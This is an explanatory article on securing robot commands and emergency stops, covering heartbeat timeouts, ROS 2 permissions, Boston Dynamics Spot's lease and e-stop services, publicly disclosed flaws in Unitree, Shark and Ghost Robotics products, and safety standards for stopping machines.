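A robot moving at one metre per second and braking at one metre per second squared travels one metre before it stops if the limit is half a second, and two and a half metres if the limit is two seconds.

A very short limit causes false stops. Suppose the tablet sends ten heartbeats a second and the robot stops after missing five in a row. If the link loses 5% of messages at random, the robot makes a false stop about once every 90 hours of driving. If it loses 16%, that happens about three times an hour. Real links often lose several messages at once, which makes long gaps more common than they would be with random losses.

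Sonaglio and colleagues found that 34 of 209 commands, about 16%, never reached the drone during an attack on a commercial 5G system from Nokia. In another attack, a device on the same network sent just 25 small packets a second. The typical round trip took 25 milliseconds, but the slowest took almost a second, and 12 of 210 commands were lost. A network can show a drone as connected throughout such an attack, so a robot should rely on the age of the last valid message and ignore the network's connection status.

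Heartbeats need the same codes and counters as commands. Otherwise an attacker could jam the operator's tablet and send fake heartbeats, and the robot would carry on as if the operator were still in contact. Even a genuine heartbeat shows only that the tablet is on and in range, so for direct steering the tablet should send heartbeats only while the operator holds down a control, like the dead-man's handle on a train.

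The right safe state depends on the machine. A wheeled robot can usually brake. A drone may hover, land or fly back, and a legged robot should lower itself while its motors still have power. A delivery robot carrying out a signed mission doesn't need constant steering, so it could continue to the next clear spot before stopping. It shouldn't travel far, though, because the lost link may also have been the operator's only way to stop it remotely.

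Anyone with a radio jammer can block the heartbeat and make the robot stop, and no code can prevent this. Stopping is normally better than driving on without supervision. When the link returns, the robot should wait for a new order from the operator before moving.

### How much delay the checks add

The time a security calculation takes depends on the method. *TBRD* (2025), a proposal for authenticating the identity signals that drones broadcast, timed two methods on a small, cheap microcontroller. A code made with a shared key took 10 milliseconds on average, while a digital signature took 1.2 seconds. A robot moving at one metre per second would travel one centimetre during the first calculation and 1.2 metres during the second.

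Designers therefore often combine the two methods. The devices use certificates and signatures once, when they connect, and then the faster codes for each command. Rebolo and colleagues cite a drone system in which authentication between drone and control station took about 213 milliseconds. An operator would hardly notice that delay at the start of a session, but it would be far too slow to repeat for every joystick movement.

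Many robots run ROS 2, open-source software that passes messages between a robot's parts and to other computers. It normally uses the DDS messaging standard, which has optional security extensions for authentication, encryption and access control. These extensions add computing work to each message. A VPN, an encrypted tunnel around all the traffic, can add further delay, and using both requires the most computing. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) compared average delays over a million samples.

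*Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication* (2026) found that security noticeably increased the delay over a wired network for messages of 32 bytes. For larger messages, ordinary variation in the computer's scheduling mattered more than the encryption. Robot commands are often short, so the added delay affects them more than it affects camera images. Protecting several messages as one batch reduces the work per message, but a stop command shouldn't wait for a batch to fill.

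Security can also reduce the number of messages a system handles per second. In tests of communication between farm machines, *Design and Benchmarking of the Data Distribution Service* (2026) measured a 77% reduction, although the protected system still carried many messages. A tablet that sends ten commands a second is unlikely to reach such a limit.

The choice of radio can affect delay much more than the choice of code. Rebolo and colleagues found that a military radio had roughly a hundred times the delay of Wi-Fi, and they recommend Wi-Fi or 5G for steering vehicles directly. The measurements give little reason to leave messages from an operator's tablet unprotected. Protecting messages is harder to justify inside the robot, where a controller may adjust a motor a thousand times a second and a 10-millisecond calculation would take too long.

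### UniPwn and the shared key

The Chinese company Unitree sells some of the most affordable walking robots. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw, called UniPwn, in how Unitree's robots connect to Wi-Fi. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), it affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. These models share firmware, the software built into a device, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD, 2025).

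Owners set up a Unitree robot's Wi-Fi over Bluetooth, and the robot checked whether the setup messages used the right key. But Unitree had built the same key into its robots, and Makris had published it in July, so the robot would accept setup messages from anyone who had the key. A second fault in the Wi-Fi setup let that person run their own programs with full control of the robot. Makris and Finisterre warned that an infected robot could automatically infect others within Bluetooth range.

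The missing safeguard was a separate key for each robot, created when the robot was paired with its owner. Counters and time limits would not have helped, because an attacker with the shared key could produce new messages with correct codes.

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025 and say it stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after they published, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to users soon. A year later, Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* cited a Tech Times report that independent researchers had not documented any public firmware fix and that production firmware still used the authentication design behind the flaw.

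Unitree also stressed that its robots work offline by default, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics addresses robot security flaw, update imminent*. Staying offline limits attacks over the internet, but UniPwn worked over Bluetooth. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and keep the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network.

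### The 2026 flaws in the Unitree G1

On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published another way to take over a Unitree humanoid, the G1 EDU. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the robot accepted the first Bluetooth setup messages from anyone nearby, without pairing. Later steps required a secret specific to that robot, but Unitree's cloud service gave it to anyone logged in to a Unitree account without checking whether they owned the robot.

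The robot should have required pairing before it accepted setup messages, and the cloud service should have checked ownership before it released the secret. DJI's servers also failed to check ownership when they gave one customer access to thousands of vacuums. An attacker who had the secret could exploit a programming error in the Wi-Fi setup and take control of the computer that runs the robot's movement. Laflamme showed that the attack could spread from one G1 to another, but he tested this only on two robots in one room.

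Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published. The check blocked his original method but didn't stop an attacker who already had a robot's secret or an account linked to the robot. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as vulnerable in *CVE-2026-76640* (2026). Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). The update reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not checked this himself.

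Messages on a robot's own network need authentication too. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), some versions of the Go2 robot dog accepted DDS messages from any device on the same network. An attacker could use this to attach a program to a button on the operator's controller, and the program ran when anyone, including the genuine operator, pressed the button.

### What a count of flaws can show

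Researchers found in 2026 that Shark vacuums and the Vision 60 robot dog, like Unitree's robots, had missing checks. On 2 December the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The security company VicOne helped build it, and CTFtime, a directory of hacking competitions, lists researchers from VicOne's laboratory as the organisers of the group's events.

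Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the first results, from data up to 16 November 2026. Of 255 records about robots, 167 (65.5%) describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without a login or any action by the user. Only 127 (49.8%) have a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the records for AI software. The group judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect people's physical safety, but this figure is not a count of injuries or attacks.

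The 65.5% is a share of published flaws, so it doesn't mean that strangers could take over two-thirds of robots. One record may cover a laboratory prototype, while another, like the one for UniPwn, covers four commercial models. The database also can't include flaws that nobody has found or published.

The number of published flaws also depends on which robots researchers choose to examine. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that they focus on Unitree largely because its robots are available and affordable. A maker of expensive robots that few outsiders can buy may have fewer published flaws without having safer products. AI is also making flaws easier to find. The security company IOActive (2026) describes tests in which an AI system was given only the name of each consumer robot and access to the machine it had to examine. As more people use such tools, the number of published flaws could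 rise even if new robots become more secure.

A confirmed fix does not show how many robots have it. A fix on the maker's servers, like Unitree's ownership check, protects every connected robot at once, whereas a firmware update protects only the robots that install it. When a record lists no confirmed fix, the maker may still have repaired the flaw without anyone outside the company testing the repair. Estimating how many robots are exposed would require knowing how many of each model are in use, which firmware each robot runs, and whether strangers can reach it by Bluetooth or over a network.

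## Deciding which commands each person may give

Once a robot has identified whose tablet or joystick sent a command, it must still check whether that person may give it. A nurse and a technician may both have genuine credentials for the same hospital robot, but only the technician should be able to drive it while a panel is open. Factory robots have enforced such limits for decades with keys and switches, often without identifying anyone.

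### Keys and switches on a factory robot

A typical factory robot is an arm inside a fence. During production nobody is inside the fence, and the arm stops if somebody opens the gate. But to teach the arm a new movement, a technician often has to stand beside it with a pendant, a handheld panel of buttons and a screen. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, sets different rules for production and teaching.

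The mode selector is a switch, usually operated with a key, that sets the arm to automatic or manual mode. In automatic mode the arm can run its program at full speed, provided the gate is shut. In manual mode it moves only while somebody directs it from the pendant. Turning the key authorises a kind of operation but doesn't start any movement. A technician who takes the key into the fenced area knows that nobody outside can switch the arm back to automatic. Leaving the key in the switch removes that protection, and the key doesn't show who turned it.

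In manual mode, only the pendant can start the arm, a rule known as single point of control. A colleague at the main cabinet can't start it, and neither can the production software. The rule doesn't apply to stopping, so anyone can still stop the arm with any emergency stop button.

Manual mode normally limits the arm to 250 millimetres per second. If the technician takes half a second to react to a wrong movement, the arm travels 12.5 centimetres. At two metres per second it would travel a metre. The limit applies to experienced technicians as well as trainees. Some robots have an additional manual mode for testing programs at higher speed, which the technician has to select deliberately.

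The pendant also has a three-position enabling switch. The arm can move only while the technician holds the switch in the middle position, and it stops if the technician lets go or squeezes hard. Squeezing stops the arm because a frightened person may clench their hand instead of opening it. After a squeeze, the technician has to release the switch completely before the arm can move again. Otherwise the arm could restart as the technician's grip loosened and the switch passed back through the middle position.

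Holding the switch allows the arm to move, and a separate button or joystick commands the movement. If two people are inside the fence, each can carry an enabling switch, and the arm moves only while both hold theirs in the middle position. The switch works much like the dead-man's handle on a train, except that the person holding it is also the person most likely to get hurt. Holding it is good evidence that the person agrees to the movement at that moment, but it doesn't show that they know how to program a robot.

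Robots that work without fences have kept some of these controls. Spot, a four-legged robot from the US company Boston Dynamics, has a manual and an automatic mode, and its operator can set the top speed of its optional arm to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 metres per second. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025), these settings limit the speed an operator can request, but the arm may briefly move faster, for example when the robot is trying to keep its balance. The slowest setting is therefore a weaker protection than the factory limit, which is also 0.25 metres per second.

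### Roles and least privilege

A key gives everyone who holds it the same powers, but software can treat people differently, usually by giving them roles. A role is a named set of permissions, such as "nurse" or "technician". Suppose 40 people in a hospital use its robots, which accept 12 kinds of command. Deciding on every command for every person would take 480 decisions. With five roles, the administrator makes 60 decisions about commands and 40 role assignments, for a total of 100. When a nurse becomes a technician, the administrator changes one entry.

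Least privilege is the principle that people and programs should have only the permissions their work requires. A nurse needs to request and cancel deliveries, but doesn't need to change the robot's software. The principle limits the damage when an identity check fails. A thief with the nurse's badge could send packages to the wrong ward but couldn't reprogram the robot.

Strict permissions can also cause harm. If a robot breaks down in front of a fire door at night, the only person nearby may be a nurse whose role doesn't allow manual driving. Hospitals have a similar problem with patient records, and many solve it with "break-glass" access, which lets staff exceed their normal permissions in an emergency but records what they did and alerts a supervisor. A robot could allow slow manual driving on the same terms.

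Accounts on Spot itself have one of two roles. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024), an administrator can configure the robot, while a user can only operate it, for example by driving it or sending it to a location. Boston Dynamics' fleet software, Orbit, has more detailed sets of permissions. It also lets administrators create temporary accounts that expire at a set time, which would suit a contractor who needs access for one afternoon. The contractor can log in with a password or a unique link. Because the link works without a password, a contractor who forwards it may also give someone else access.

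The same principle can apply to equipment and to the maker's staff. A device attached to Spot's back can use the robot's services only after a logged-in user approves it. Boston Dynamics says its staff connect remotely for repairs only with advance notice and the customer's consent. Customers can also block the connection altogether. The staff's credentials work on only one robot and expire after a short time, whereas the Subaru website gave employees access to every car. A log records which employee received access to which robot.

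### Certificates and permissions in ROS 2

A robot also has to limit what its own programs may do. In ROS 2, programs send and receive messages on named topics, such as "wheel speeds" or "camera images". Unless the robot's builder turns on the security extensions, any program that can reach the network can send on any topic. A security flaw in the camera program could then let an attacker drive the wheels.

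With security on, an administrator sets up an authority, which is a key for signing certificates and permissions. Each program, or group of programs, gets a private key, a certificate and a permissions file that lists the topics on which it may send or receive, with a start date and an end date. The authority signs this file, so the program can't add permissions to it. A second signed file contains rules for the whole system, such as whether to encrypt messages and whether to accept programs without a certificate.

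When two programs connect, they check each other's certificates and permissions files. They then exchange messages only on the topics that both files allow. The permissions for a hospital delivery robot might look like this:

| Program | Delivery requests | Camera images | Wheel speeds | Stop commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward tablet app | Send | No | No | Send |
| Technician's app | No | Receive | Send | Send |
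| Camera program | No | Send | No | No |
| Planner | Receive | Receive | Send | Send |
| Motor controller | No | No | Receive | Receive |

Suppose a nurse uses a tablet app to ask for a package to go to Room 101. The app sends a delivery request to the planner, the planner sends wheel speeds to the motor controller, and the motor controller turns the wheels. If an attacker takes over the camera program and sends wheel speeds from it, the motor controller rejects them because the camera program's file doesn't include the wheel-speed topic.

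The attacker could still send false camera images, which the planner would accept. The file controls which topics a program may use but not what the messages contain, so it also can't limit the tablet app to Room 101. That limit requires a further check, such as the signed missions that Chepuri and Srivastava use for AI planners.

The permissions also belong to programs, not people, so a trainee who borrows the nurse's tablet gets the nurse's permissions. Giving nurses and technicians separate apps, as in the table, lets ROS 2 partly distinguish between the two roles, but each app still has to check who is using it. A fleet server that can command every robot in the building must also check who sent each request. If it forwards requests under its own certificate without checking the sender's role, even the least trusted clerk can give any command that the server can.

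### Withdrawing a permission

Suppose a technician leaves the hospital and keeps a laptop that contains the technician's app and its private key. ROS 2 has no central server that every command passes through, so the administrator can't block the laptop by deleting it from a server's list. Each program presents its own signed files, and other programs accept them until the files expire. The standard setup tools make certificates valid for ten years by default. Writing a stricter permissions file doesn't solve the problem, because the old file still has a valid signature and an attacker can keep presenting it.

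One way to limit the use of a stolen certificate is to make certificates expire sooner. If a certificate is valid for *L* days and is stolen at a random moment in that time, the thief can use it for *L*/2 days on average. That is five years for a ten-year certificate and 12 hours for a one-day certificate. But one-day certificates must be renewed every day, so if the authority that issues them failed over a weekend, the whole fleet could be out of service by Monday. A stop button wired directly to the motors needs no certificate, so it would still work.

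The other option is a revocation list, which names certificates that the robots should no longer accept. Some versions of the messaging software can read one, but the administrator has to create it and deliver it to every robot, including those that are switched off or out of range. Programs typically check credentials when they connect, so the administrator may also need to restart the robot to cut off a program that is already connected.

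Researchers have also found weaknesses in the design. In 2019 a team showed that programs exchanged their permissions files unencrypted when they connected, so anyone listening on the network could learn which program was allowed to send wheel speeds and was worth attacking. In 2022 another team, which modelled ROS 2's security mathematically, reported four flaws.

Robot makers may also leave the security extensions off. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2025-41109*, a 2025 software version of the Vision 60, a robot dog made by Ghost Robotics, ran ROS 2 without authentication by default. The network ports on its body accepted any device. A person with brief physical access could attach a small Wi-Fi transmitter and then reach the robot's internal network from a distance.

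### Who has control of Spot

In the hospital example, the technician's app and the planner are both allowed to send wheel speeds. If they send different speeds at the same time, the permissions files don't specify which speed the motor controller should follow. Factories solve this with a single point of control. Boston Dynamics' Spot robot uses a lease, a temporary right to control the robot that only one client can hold at a time. A client is any program or device that connects to Spot, including the operator's tablet.

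Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* explains that a client acquires the lease, includes it with every command, and returns it when the work is done. Clients that only read information, such as camera images, don't need a lease. A lease can cover all of Spot or only the legs, the arm or the gripper, so one program can walk the robot to a valve while another operates the arm.

Every lease has a number, and each new lease gets a higher one. Suppose the operator's tablet holds lease 5 and an inspection program then takes control with lease 6. The program lets Spot's navigation software control the walking under a sub-lease, written [6, 1]. If the operator now pushes the joystick, the tablet's command might arrive with the lease [5, 13]. Spot compares the first numbers and refuses the command because 5 is lower than 6, whatever the second number is.

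The lease number shows which sender took control most recently, while the similar message counter that protects against replay puts one sender's messages in order. The lease number isn't secret. Boston Dynamics describes its purpose as preventing accidental commands from disturbing the current owner; the login keeps strangers out.

The lease holder also has to check in regularly. If it stops, the lease becomes "stale" and another client may acquire it. The first client keeps control if it reconnects before another client takes the lease. According to Boston Dynamics' *Understanding Spot Programming*, Spot sits down if it can and then powers off when the lease holder has not checked in for too long.

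### Handover and takeover

In an ordinary handover, the first client returns the lease and the second acquires it. Spot also lets a client take the lease by force while another client holds it. Boston Dynamics says only a human who knows what they are taking control from should use this option. A supervisor might need it if a colleague is about to drive the robot down a staircase by mistake.

That advice depends on the people who write and use the software. DroneDeploy, whose software can run Spot on inspections, has an "acquire" function that takes the lease by force if another client holds it. In Boston Dynamics' own software, "acquire" works only when no client holds the lease. Someone used to Boston Dynamics' version could therefore interrupt a colleague by accident.

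Spot's two roles don't separate people who may take over control from people who may only drive. In a hospital, a third role could make that distinction. The takeover screen could also show who has control and what the robot is doing, and the robot could stop moving before it accepts the new operator. Without that pause, the new operator might take over a moving robot before they can see the corridor clearly.

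Factory robots are stricter. While the technician is beside the arm in manual mode, nobody can take control away from the pendant. A supervisor who sees a mistake can press the emergency stop but can't steer the arm. The same rule would suit a hospital robot during maintenance. It would suit remote driving less well, since a remote operator may lose the connection and somebody nearby may need to move the robot out of a doorway.

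Most requests don't need a handover. If three nurses want deliveries, the fleet software can hold the lease all morning and queue their requests. The hospital then has to decide whose request comes first, which is more a question of medical urgency than of control. A nurse needs to take the lease, or find someone who can, only when someone has to steer the robot directly.

### Stopping Spot without the lease

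A client can stop Spot without holding the lease, but it needs a login. According to Boston Dynamics' programming guide, one client can control the robot while others act as stop devices. In the code Boston Dynamics (2023) publishes for these devices, a stop message contains the kind of stop, the device's identity, and a challenge and response, but no lease. The guide's list of services shows that the stop service requires a user's login, and each device must also register with the robot. A colleague with a registered tablet can therefore stop Spot without taking over the driving, but a passer-by with an ordinary phone can't.

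Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* describes one stop that cuts power to the motors immediately and another that first lets Spot try to halt and sit down. Any one registered device can order a stop, and the others can't overrule it. The motors can't power on again while any hardware or software stop is active, according to the company's *Robot Services*.

The devices also have to keep checking in. Spot sends each one a number, and the device sends it back with every binary 0 changed to 1 and every 1 changed to 0. A correct reply shows that the device is still running and the connection still works. It doesn't prove who is replying, because it takes no secret key, unlike the challenge and response in a car key. The evidence of identity comes from the login.

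If a registered stop device stops communicating for too long, Spot cuts power to its motors. The programming guide gives nine seconds as an example limit. At one metre per second, a robot could walk nine metres in that time, although Boston Dynamics also advises clients to send short commands that expire unless renewed. Adding stop devices lets more people stop the robot but also creates more connections that can fail. If each tablet caused a false stop once every 90 hours by losing contact, a robot with three tablets would stop falsely about once every 30 hours.

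Since version 3.3 of Spot's software, customers have been able to run the robot without this service, so whether a colleague can stop it remotely depends on the customer's setup. A client can also replace the list of stop devices. Doing so cuts motor power if the robot is running, and after it restarts, devices missing from the new list can no longer stop it. In Boston Dynamics' code, a device that detects that it has been removed from the list disables itself and reports an error, so that its user doesn't rely on a stop button that no longer works.

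People without a login need a physical way to stop the robot. DroneDeploy's *E-Stop* describes a button at the rear of Spot that cuts power to the motors. Pressing it may be risky if the robot has an arm, because the robot goes limp within a fifth of a second and the arm can swing as it falls. Boston Dynamics' manual calls for a clearance of 1.2 metres in front of and behind the robot and two metres at the sides, so anyone pressing the button is standing too close. On stairs or a slope, the robot may also tip over.

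### A Shark certificate that worked on other people's vacuums

A robot vacuum has few users and may need only one basic permission rule, that each machine's credential should work only for that machine. In 2026 a security researcher known as tokay0 found that Shark vacuums, made by the US company SharkNinja, broke this rule. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) describes how tokay0 took one vacuum apart and examined the certificate it used to connect to Amazon's cloud service. The certificate was valid, but its permissions let the holder send and receive messages for any Shark device in the same Amazon region, a large geographical area with its own data centres.

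The vacuums also accepted messages that could run programs with full control of the machine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, someone with one vacuum's certificate could therefore reach another household's camera, home map and Wi-Fi password. The researcher tested this only on vacuums he had bought, and got a live camera picture from a different model.

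Over 24 hours in one region, he counted 1,517,605 serial numbers, and devices with 673,816 of those numbers (44%) replied to a test message. He did not take control of them, and a reply does not prove that the full attack would have worked on every model. If the permissions had been set correctly, a stolen certificate would have given access to only one vacuum.

Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State called the Shark vacuum's vulnerability "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure" (quoted in Rogerson, 2026, *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*). The cloud service correctly recognised the certificate as Shark's but gave it too much access. Unitree's cloud service made a related mistake when it gave users robots' secrets without checking that they owned the robots. Spot's login tokens are more limited, since each is valid only on the robot that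 issued it.

Better protection inside the vacuum would have made the certificate harder to extract, and is worth adding. It4sec's *Hack one Shark vacuum & control millions of them* recommends tokay0's report, *No Shark is Safe*, as an example of why hardware security matters beyond a single device. But a company that sells more than a million vacuums has to expect that somebody will open one and extract its certificate, and narrow permissions limit the damage when that happens.

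SharkNinja could correct the permissions on its cloud account without updating any vacuums, but doing so took nearly five months. The researcher says he reported the flaw on 1 March and that on 3 July the company promised to give him a completion date by 10 July, but never did. He published in mid-July. Rogerson reports that SharkNinja fixed the flaw on 20 July, and the company told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed" it.

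### A second controller on the Vision 60

INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) describes three flaws that affected control of a single robot. Víctor Manuel Charro García, Adrián Campazas Vega and Claudia Álvarez Aparicio found them in version 5.5.0 of the Vision 60's mobile app. To exploit them, an attacker first had to get onto the robot's local network.

The most basic flaw was missing authentication. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network could open its administration page, watch the cameras, move the robot and operate its emergency stop. The Wi-Fi password was the only barrier to full control, and everyone who knew it had the same powers.

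Another flaw let a second person join while the real operator was using the robot. The robot didn't properly check whether the second app was genuine or whether the session already had a controller. The intruder could watch the video and control some functions while the operator stayed connected and noticed nothing. INCIBE says this gave only partial control, but that could still confuse an operator, who might mistake an unexpected movement for a mechanical fault. A lease would have required the robot to refuse the second controller or record a change of owner, and a message on the operator's screen could have revealed the attempt.

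The third flaw was that messages between the app and the robot had no cryptographic protection. Someone on the same network could get between the two, disconnect the operator, take over communication with the robot and keep the operator from regaining control. With authentication codes on commands and heartbeats, the robot could have rejected forged commands and stopped once it lost contact with the operator.

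A lease without authentication could have made the third attack worse. If the robot accepted lease requests from anyone on the network, the attacker could take the lease, and the robot would reject the real operator's commands as out of date. The operator needs a way to recover control that the attacker can't use, such as a key switch on the robot's body or a second controller that the owner has already paired.

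INCIBE rated two of the flaws 8.7 out of 10 for severity and the one that allowed a second controller 7.7. It knew of no fix when it published them on 27 July 2026. In October 2025 it had already published three flaws in an earlier version of the Vision 60's software, one of which it rated critical (*Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, 2025). If an attacker disconnects the operator, the operator can't use the app's stop button either, so someone near the robot needs a way to stop it that doesn't depend on the network.

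## Why an emergency stop needs no permission

In March 2026 a video spread online of a humanoid robot dancing in a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. According to KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*, the robot moved too close to a table and hit it with its hands, sending chopsticks and sauce flying. An employee struggled to pull it away. Two more came to help, and the robot kept marching on the spot while they held it. The staff finally deactivated it, and it froze in the middle of a dance move.

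One employee was looking at her phone during the struggle. TechCrunch's *Employees had to restrain a dancing humanoid robot after it went wild* (2026) suggests that she was perhaps trying to control the robot through an app, and that it may have had a kill switch the staff didn't know how to use, but the video confirms neither point.

The struggle would have looked the same whether the robot had no emergency button or had one that nobody knew about. Some viewers concluded that it had none, and Tangermann's *Robot Goes Berserk in California Restaurant, Dragged Away by Staff* quotes one who asked why there wasn't a big red button on its back. Boran's *The robot didn’t go rogue* leaves the question open and argues that, either way, stopping a robot shouldn't depend on a permission on one employee's phone.

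Haidilao told NBC News that the robot was not "malfunctioning or out of control" and had been closer to the table than usual at a guest's request. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026) reports that an employee told the Mercury News somebody had accidentally started a more vigorous dance. The employee also said that the only result was some spilled sauce. Both explanations could be true, and neither involves a broken robot.

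TechCrunch thought the robot looked like an X2, made by the Chinese company AgiBot. According to AgiBot's manual, the user makes an emergency stop by pressing three buttons at once (L1, R1 and Create) on a wireless game controller, and the robot's joints go limp and it collapses. The robot in the video froze instead, so if it was an X2, the staff probably stopped it some other way. An employee who hadn't read the manual would be unlikely to guess the right buttons.

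### How the button works

A conventional emergency stop is a red button on a yellow background. It latches, which means it stays down after someone presses it. A frightened person can therefore hit the button and run, and the machine will stay stopped.

The button is normally part of a circuit that must carry current for the machine to run. Pressing the button breaks the circuit. A cut cable or loose plug also breaks it, so these faults stop the machine instead of leaving it running with a button that doesn't work. A European Commission document on emergency stop devices calls for switches with "direct opening action", in which rigid parts, rather than a spring, transmit the force of the hand to the contacts. This can separate the contacts even if they have stuck together.

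Most industrial machines have two of these circuits, and either one can stop the machine. If each circuit fails once in a thousand presses, and the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in a million. But some causes, such as water in the button's housing, disable both at once. If 2% of failures have a shared cause like this, the stop fails about once in 50,000 presses. A monitoring device compares the two circuits each time someone presses the button. If only one has opened, the machine still stops, and the device prevents a restart until someone repairs the fault.

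Manufacturers calculate how often such a system can be expected to fail. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* gives the emergency stop on one of the company's factory arms a dangerous failure rate of 2.87 × 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour, or about one dangerous failure a year among 4,000 arms running continuously. Devices such as light curtains trigger the arm's protective stop, which has a rate about six times as high.

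Emergency stop buttons wear out. MiR's *Emergency stop*, part of the documentation for a mobile robot, warns that a button used too many times may fail in an emergency. MiR tells users to make ordinary stops through the robot's normal controls and to check regularly that every emergency button works.

An emergency stop takes priority over every other function. A start command can't cancel it, and it works in both manual and automatic modes.

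### Three ways to stop a motor

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, divides stops into three categories:

| Category | What happens | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power immediately | Yes |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then the motors lose power | Yes |
| 2 | The machine brakes under control and the motors keep their power | No |

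Category 0 is the simplest, because it works even if the machine's software has failed. But cutting the power doesn't always stop a machine quickly. Suppose a wheeled robot without mechanical brakes is moving at one metre per second. If it loses power and friction slows it at 0.1 metres per second squared, it rolls five metres. If its motors brake it at one metre per second squared, it stops in half a metre.

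Category 1 gives the shorter stopping distance, but the motors and their controller must keep working for a moment longer. Designers therefore often add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, even if the braking has failed.

Category 2 leaves the motors powered, so a later fault could set the machine moving again. It suits protective stops because an arm that pauses when someone steps through a light curtain can resume work quickly. Doosan's arm can use any of the three categories for a protective stop, but only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

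A humanoid doesn't fit this scheme well, because it normally needs power to stay standing. The robot in Cupertino probably still had power in its joints when it froze. If so, this was a category 2 stop, which ended the dancing but wouldn't qualify as an emergency stop on a factory machine.

### Release, then restart

Suppose a machine catches a worker's sleeve and a colleague presses the emergency stop. While the colleague is helping the worker, a third person sees the pressed button and twists it to release it. If releasing the button restarted the machine, the machine would pull the worker in.

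The European Union's machinery regulation requires the stop command to last until someone deliberately releases the device. Releasing it must not restart the machine, only allow a restart. ISO 13850, the international standard on emergency stops, also requires someone to reset the device by hand where it was triggered. If three people press three buttons, someone has to go to each one, which gives them a chance to see why it was pressed.

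The regulation sets conditions for starting a machine but doesn't specify a rank or job that entitles someone to restart one. The operator must be able to make sure from the control position that nobody is in danger, or the machine must be unable to start while someone is in the danger zone. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and leave people time to get away or prevent the start. As with any other start, the employer or owner decides who may give the command, and should also require a check of what went wrong. Skild Robotics' *Safety*, a guide for people who operate robots in public places, requires staff to inspect a robot after a fall and submit an incident report before they resume work.

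The rules for restarting after a protective stop can be looser. The regulation allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without human action if this creates no danger, so a delivery robot that stopped for a pedestrian may continue once the path is clear. On Doosan's arm, an optional setting lets a person resume work after a protective stop by pushing the arm, provided its tool is in an area set aside for working with people. The push doesn't identify the person, so a visitor who bumped into the arm could restart it.

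AgiBot's X2 doesn't separate releasing the stop from restarting the robot as clearly. According to the manual, pressing two buttons on the controller cancels the emergency stop and puts the robot into a powered posture, which is sitting in one passage and standing in another. Someone kneeling beside the collapsed robot would want to know which, and would be safer if the first press only released the stop.

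Pressing the emergency stop button isn't enough to protect a technician working inside a machine, because anyone can release the button. So technicians switch off the power supply and lock the switch with their own padlock.

### What a login would cost

The person who sees the danger may be a cleaner, a customer or someone whose hand is stuck. The operator may be in another room or hurt. A stop that requires a badge or PIN is useless to anyone without one, and may be useless to an employee whose badge is in a coat pocket.

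Authentication delays even people with the right credential. If entering a PIN takes four seconds, a robot moving at one metre per second travels four metres before it starts to brake. People also make mistakes under stress, phones lock themselves, and gloves or wet hands can keep a touchscreen or fingerprint reader from working. Tangermann reports that one employee in Cupertino was holding the robot by the neck while using her phone.

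The benefit of a login is that it prevents some needless stops. Suppose again that an injury does a thousand times as much harm as a needless stop, so *H* = 1,000*D*. Let *q* be the share of presses that would prevent an injury. Suppose also that a login blocks every needless stop but keeps one in twenty people from stopping the machine in time when the danger is real. The login then does more harm than good if

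*qH*/20 > (1 − *q*)*D*,

which is true whenever *q* is above 1/51, or about 2%. These figures are invented, and they favour the login by assuming that it never lets a needless stop through. Even so, at least 50 of every 51 presses would have to be needless before the login was worth having.

That could happen with a machine in a public place, where people might stop it for fun or to cause disruption, as they have on railways. The calculation also assumes that a needless stop only causes a delay. If stopping the machine can injure someone, *D* is much larger and the case for letting anyone press the button is weaker.

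### What the standards and the law require

ISO 13850, last revised in 2015, defines an emergency stop as something a person triggers with a single action. A stop button in a phone app doesn't meet that definition if the person must first unlock the phone and open the app. The standard also calls for buttons that operators and others who may need them can reach directly and press without danger. It allows measures against accidental presses, such as a collar around the button, as long as they don't hinder someone who needs to use it.

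The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, requires an emergency stop at the control stations from which a person can start the robot. The stop must override the robot's other controls. The edition also adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could make the robot unsafe. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

The EU regulation is binding, and most of it applies from 20 January 2027. Until then the older machinery directive remains in force, and sellers may keep selling machines that entered the EU market under it before that date. The regulation requires emergency stops that are clearly visible, quickly accessible and available at all times in every operating mode. When a machine has several control positions, using one must normally disable the others, except for their stop controls.

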